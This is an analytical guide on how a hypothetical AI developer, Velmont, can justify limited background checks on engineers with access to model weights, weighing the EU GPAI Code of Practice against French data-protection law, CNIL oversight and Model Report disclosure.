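The Model Report is due by the time Velmont places the model on the market, which may be months after staff began working with the weights. Velmont can raise doubtful points earlier, in its Safety and Security Framework, which describes its overall approach to systemic risk. It could also take them to the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which the European Commission says exists to help companies apply the Code coherently. For its most capable models, Velmont must generally update the report at least every six months, so it can reuse the figures from its six-monthly access review.

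### Whether a limited check is a departure

Velmont needs to justify a substitute only if its check on a Paris engineer falls short of the "background checks" in Appendix 4.4, a term the Code does not define. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals with a different part of the Code, but its method of interpretation could be used here. That method considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the provision's purpose, along with proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have a practical effect.

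In ordinary language, an enquiry into someone's identity, career and outside interests is a background check, even if it does not include a criminal record check. The surrounding text supports this reading, because the drafters set precise standards for some measures, such as encryption with at least 256-bit security, but no minimum content for background checks. They also recognised that other EU laws complement the chapter, and Article 10 GDPR is one of those laws.

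A check must do enough to serve the measure's purpose. Looking at an applicant's passport would expose an impostor but not a conflict of interest, so a company that did only that would have trouble calling it a background check. Velmont's check on Hugo goes well beyond that, so it should count. Velmont asks the researcher with eight years' service only about outside interests and ties to governments, so it is less certain that this check counts.

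Velmont should still include a fallback argument. If the AI Office decided that background checks must cover criminal records and the report contained no justification, Velmont would have made a departure without explaining it. It can say in one sentence that it considers its check sufficient, then explain why the objective is met even if the AI Office disagrees.

### The fallback argument for a Paris engineer

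The argument should describe the post rather than Hugo. Velmont could write:

1. The objective in Appendix 4.4, point 1 is to protect the weights from insiders who try to gain access through work.
2. French law does not let us obtain an official criminal record for training-cluster engineers. At most, we could look at an extract that the candidate brings, without recording what it contains. It covers only French convictions, mainly long prison sentences, so we do not ask for it.
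3. A full record might have revealed an applicant with a conviction for stealing secrets, computer crime or bribery. It would not have revealed a spy with a clean record, or an engineer who became dishonest after joining.
4. We verify identity in person and confirm five years of employment. Nobody can export weights without two approvals. Engineers use separate workstations with a monthly limit on outgoing data, at which stealing even a compressed copy would take more than eight years. A second engineer approves every change to the training code, and we keep earlier copies of the model so that we can detect and undo tampering.
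5. Several dishonest employees could still work together, and one could take away know-how. We will review this justification if the access list exceeds 50 people or a tester defeats the approval rule.

The second step includes the small opening that French law leaves for the check. A reviewer who knew about the extract would doubt the rest of the argument after reading that France forbids the check altogether.

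The fourth step includes a control that Velmont would have to add, because Hugo can write to the weights as well as read them, and limits on exports do not stop an engineer from damaging a model.

Velmont also needs evidence that these controls work. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, arguments based on access controls and monitoring are strongest when regular adversarial tests confirm them. Velmont could give outside testers the same permissions as Hugo, ask them to steal or alter a dummy model, and report how far they got. If an independent firm has reviewed Velmont's security, Measure 7.4 requires Velmont to include any available report of that review, as far as confidentiality allows.

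The same text would be wrong for Dublin, where Velmont could perhaps lawfully ask about convictions but has decided not to. Velmont must present that departure as its own choice.

### What an AI Office reviewer might doubt

A reviewer could object that the objective concerns people trying to get in, while access limits start to work only once they are inside. Velmont can reply that the objective is to protect the weights, which is met even if an infiltrator is hired, as long as they can't steal or damage the model.

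The reviewer might object that, on this reading, the entry on background checks adds nothing to the Code's separate entries on access. That would be a good objection to a company that had stopped vetting staff, but Velmont still checks everyone it hires for a job with access to model weights. It only has to show that those checks are adequate without criminal records.

Velmont might also be counting the same protection twice. A reviewer could fairly say that access limits and reviews the Code already calls for do not make up for a missing check. Velmont should therefore mark which controls go beyond the listed measures. The two approvals, the separate workstations and the second engineer's review of training code all go beyond them. Recital (f) of the Code supports Velmont's case because it recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better security more efficiently.

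With those additions, the argument should succeed for criminal records, which would expose few of the people Velmont fears.

### What a data protection authority might doubt

The French data protection authority, CNIL, could use the same argument to challenge Velmont: if access controls protect the weights so well, Velmont may have no need to ask Hugo's former employers anything. CNIL can order Velmont to provide the information it needs for an investigation under Article 58 GDPR, so Velmont should write the Model Report assuming that CNIL may read it.

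Velmont's best answer is that its controls depend on the checks. The approval rule relies on the approver knowing who is asking and not being that person's accomplice. If one engineer in 60 were malicious and all had joined independently, the chance that Hugo and a given colleague were both malicious would be only one in 3,600. But an intelligence service that had placed one engineer could try to place another, and then the approval rule might fail. Meeting each recruit in person and confirming their career makes a second placement harder.

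This answer is strong for the identity check but weaker for the employment check, because a trained spy may have a genuine career. If the CNIL rejected the employment check, Velmont could ask for published work or a technical interview instead.

Velmont should use the same list of threats in the Model Report and the impact assessment. If it told the AI Office that its access controls were nearly perfect and told CNIL that they were too weak to rely on, either regulator could use the other document against it. The two tests also overlap, because the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" measures as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. So even under the Code, it isn't enough that a check might be useful.

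### If the two regulators disagree

The Code has no procedure for such a dispute. The AI Act does not change the GDPR, so the AI Office cannot authorise a check that the GDPR forbids. CNIL cannot decide whether Velmont's cybersecurity meets Article 55.

If CNIL ordered Velmont to stop a check, Velmont would have to comply unless a court suspended or overturned the order. It should then update the Model Report and add a control that needs less personal data, such as a third approval for exports. If the AI Office wanted more vetting, Velmont should ask which threat was still uncovered and offer a technical measure against it. If they could not agree, the Commission can require specific measures or fine the company. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also lists restricting access to a model among the Commission's powers.

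A fine under Article 101 of the AI Act requires an intentional or negligent infringement. A company that had explained the legal obstacle, tested its substitute and reported the remaining risk would have a good defence against a charge of negligence. It could also challenge a fine before the EU courts.

The AI Office and CNIL ought to talk to each other before it comes to that. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice required a competition authority to consult the data protection authorities when its case depended on the GDPR. The judgment concerned national authorities, but it relied on the duty of sincere cooperation, which is also a good reason for the AI Office to consult CNIL. Velmont can suggest this and send both regulators the same papers.

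### What developers disclose about vetting

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework it maintains under the Code. On vetting, it says only that employees and contractors "are screened". It also mentions regular training and monitoring for anomalous activity. It does not explain which posts the screening covers or what it includes, and it does not mention integrity tests. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code, but the summary does not say whether screening differs between countries, for example between engineers in Dublin and those in San Francisco.

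Anthropic's framework is more specific about which attackers its security is meant to stop. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard clearly defines which attackers are in and out of scope, and that it requires access controls, monitoring and audits. The clear scope reveals a weakness, because it excludes sophisticated insiders.

The template by METR includes insider-threat mitigations in its summary of the security a developer should have. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes much fuller disclosure to regulators:

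- a summary of pre-hiring checks for high-risk roles
- approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each level of access
- how the company identifies and handles worrying behaviour
- breaches of security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm
- the number of people flagged, as far as employment and privacy law allow.

The proposal would put these details in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use them. It would also have companies explain any evidence they leave out and present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. For Velmont, that would mean stating that its approval rule might fail against two spies.

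The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold alert thresholds, but a poor reason to withhold what a background check includes. Velmont has to give every candidate that information, so a spy could get it by applying for a job. Velmont should publish the types of check for each role and note where they differ by country.

### Keeping people out of the report

Under Measure 7.7, Signatories give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. Velmont should therefore leave names out of the report from the start rather than plan to redact them later. The AI Office has a duty of confidentiality under Article 78 of the AI Act, but it doesn't need to know who Hugo is to judge whether his post is secure.

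Removing names is not enough to anonymise such a small group. If Velmont hired only one cluster engineer in Paris this year, most of Hugo's colleagues would recognise him from a reference to "a Paris recruit with a gap in his career". Velmont should combine figures from all three offices and replace small numbers with "fewer than five". If that hides nearly all the figures, it can report totals over several years.

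The AI Office may still want proof that the checks took place. Velmont can offer a list with a code for each person, the date they passed and the date they first gained access. It should not send the vetting files.

Velmont also should not keep vetting files for a future investigation. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. Velmont might therefore have to defend a decision long after deleting the files behind it. It can do so by keeping the criteria, the justification and the overall figures, which don't need to name anyone. The Code's own ten-year retention rule covers descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures, not vetting files.

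### Signs of a programme that exists only on paper

A Model Report can describe careful vetting that hardly happens. A board member, works council or AI Office reviewer should be suspicious if:

- the number of people with access in the report is lower than the number of accounts that can open the weights
- some people gained access before their check was complete
- every country has the same checks, although the law differs
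- the six-monthly review never removes anyone, even after staff have changed jobs
- the company reports integrity tests without dates or results
- contractors and outside evaluators with access to the weights are missing from the vetting records
- emergency exceptions to the approval rule have no expiry date
- the yearly review of the Framework, which must record any failure to follow it, has never found one.

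None of these signs proves that a company is hiding something. A better test is for the reviewer to pick five codes at random from the access list and compare each person's check date with their first login. The reviewer should then ask an engineer to request an export with only one approval and see whether the system blocks it.
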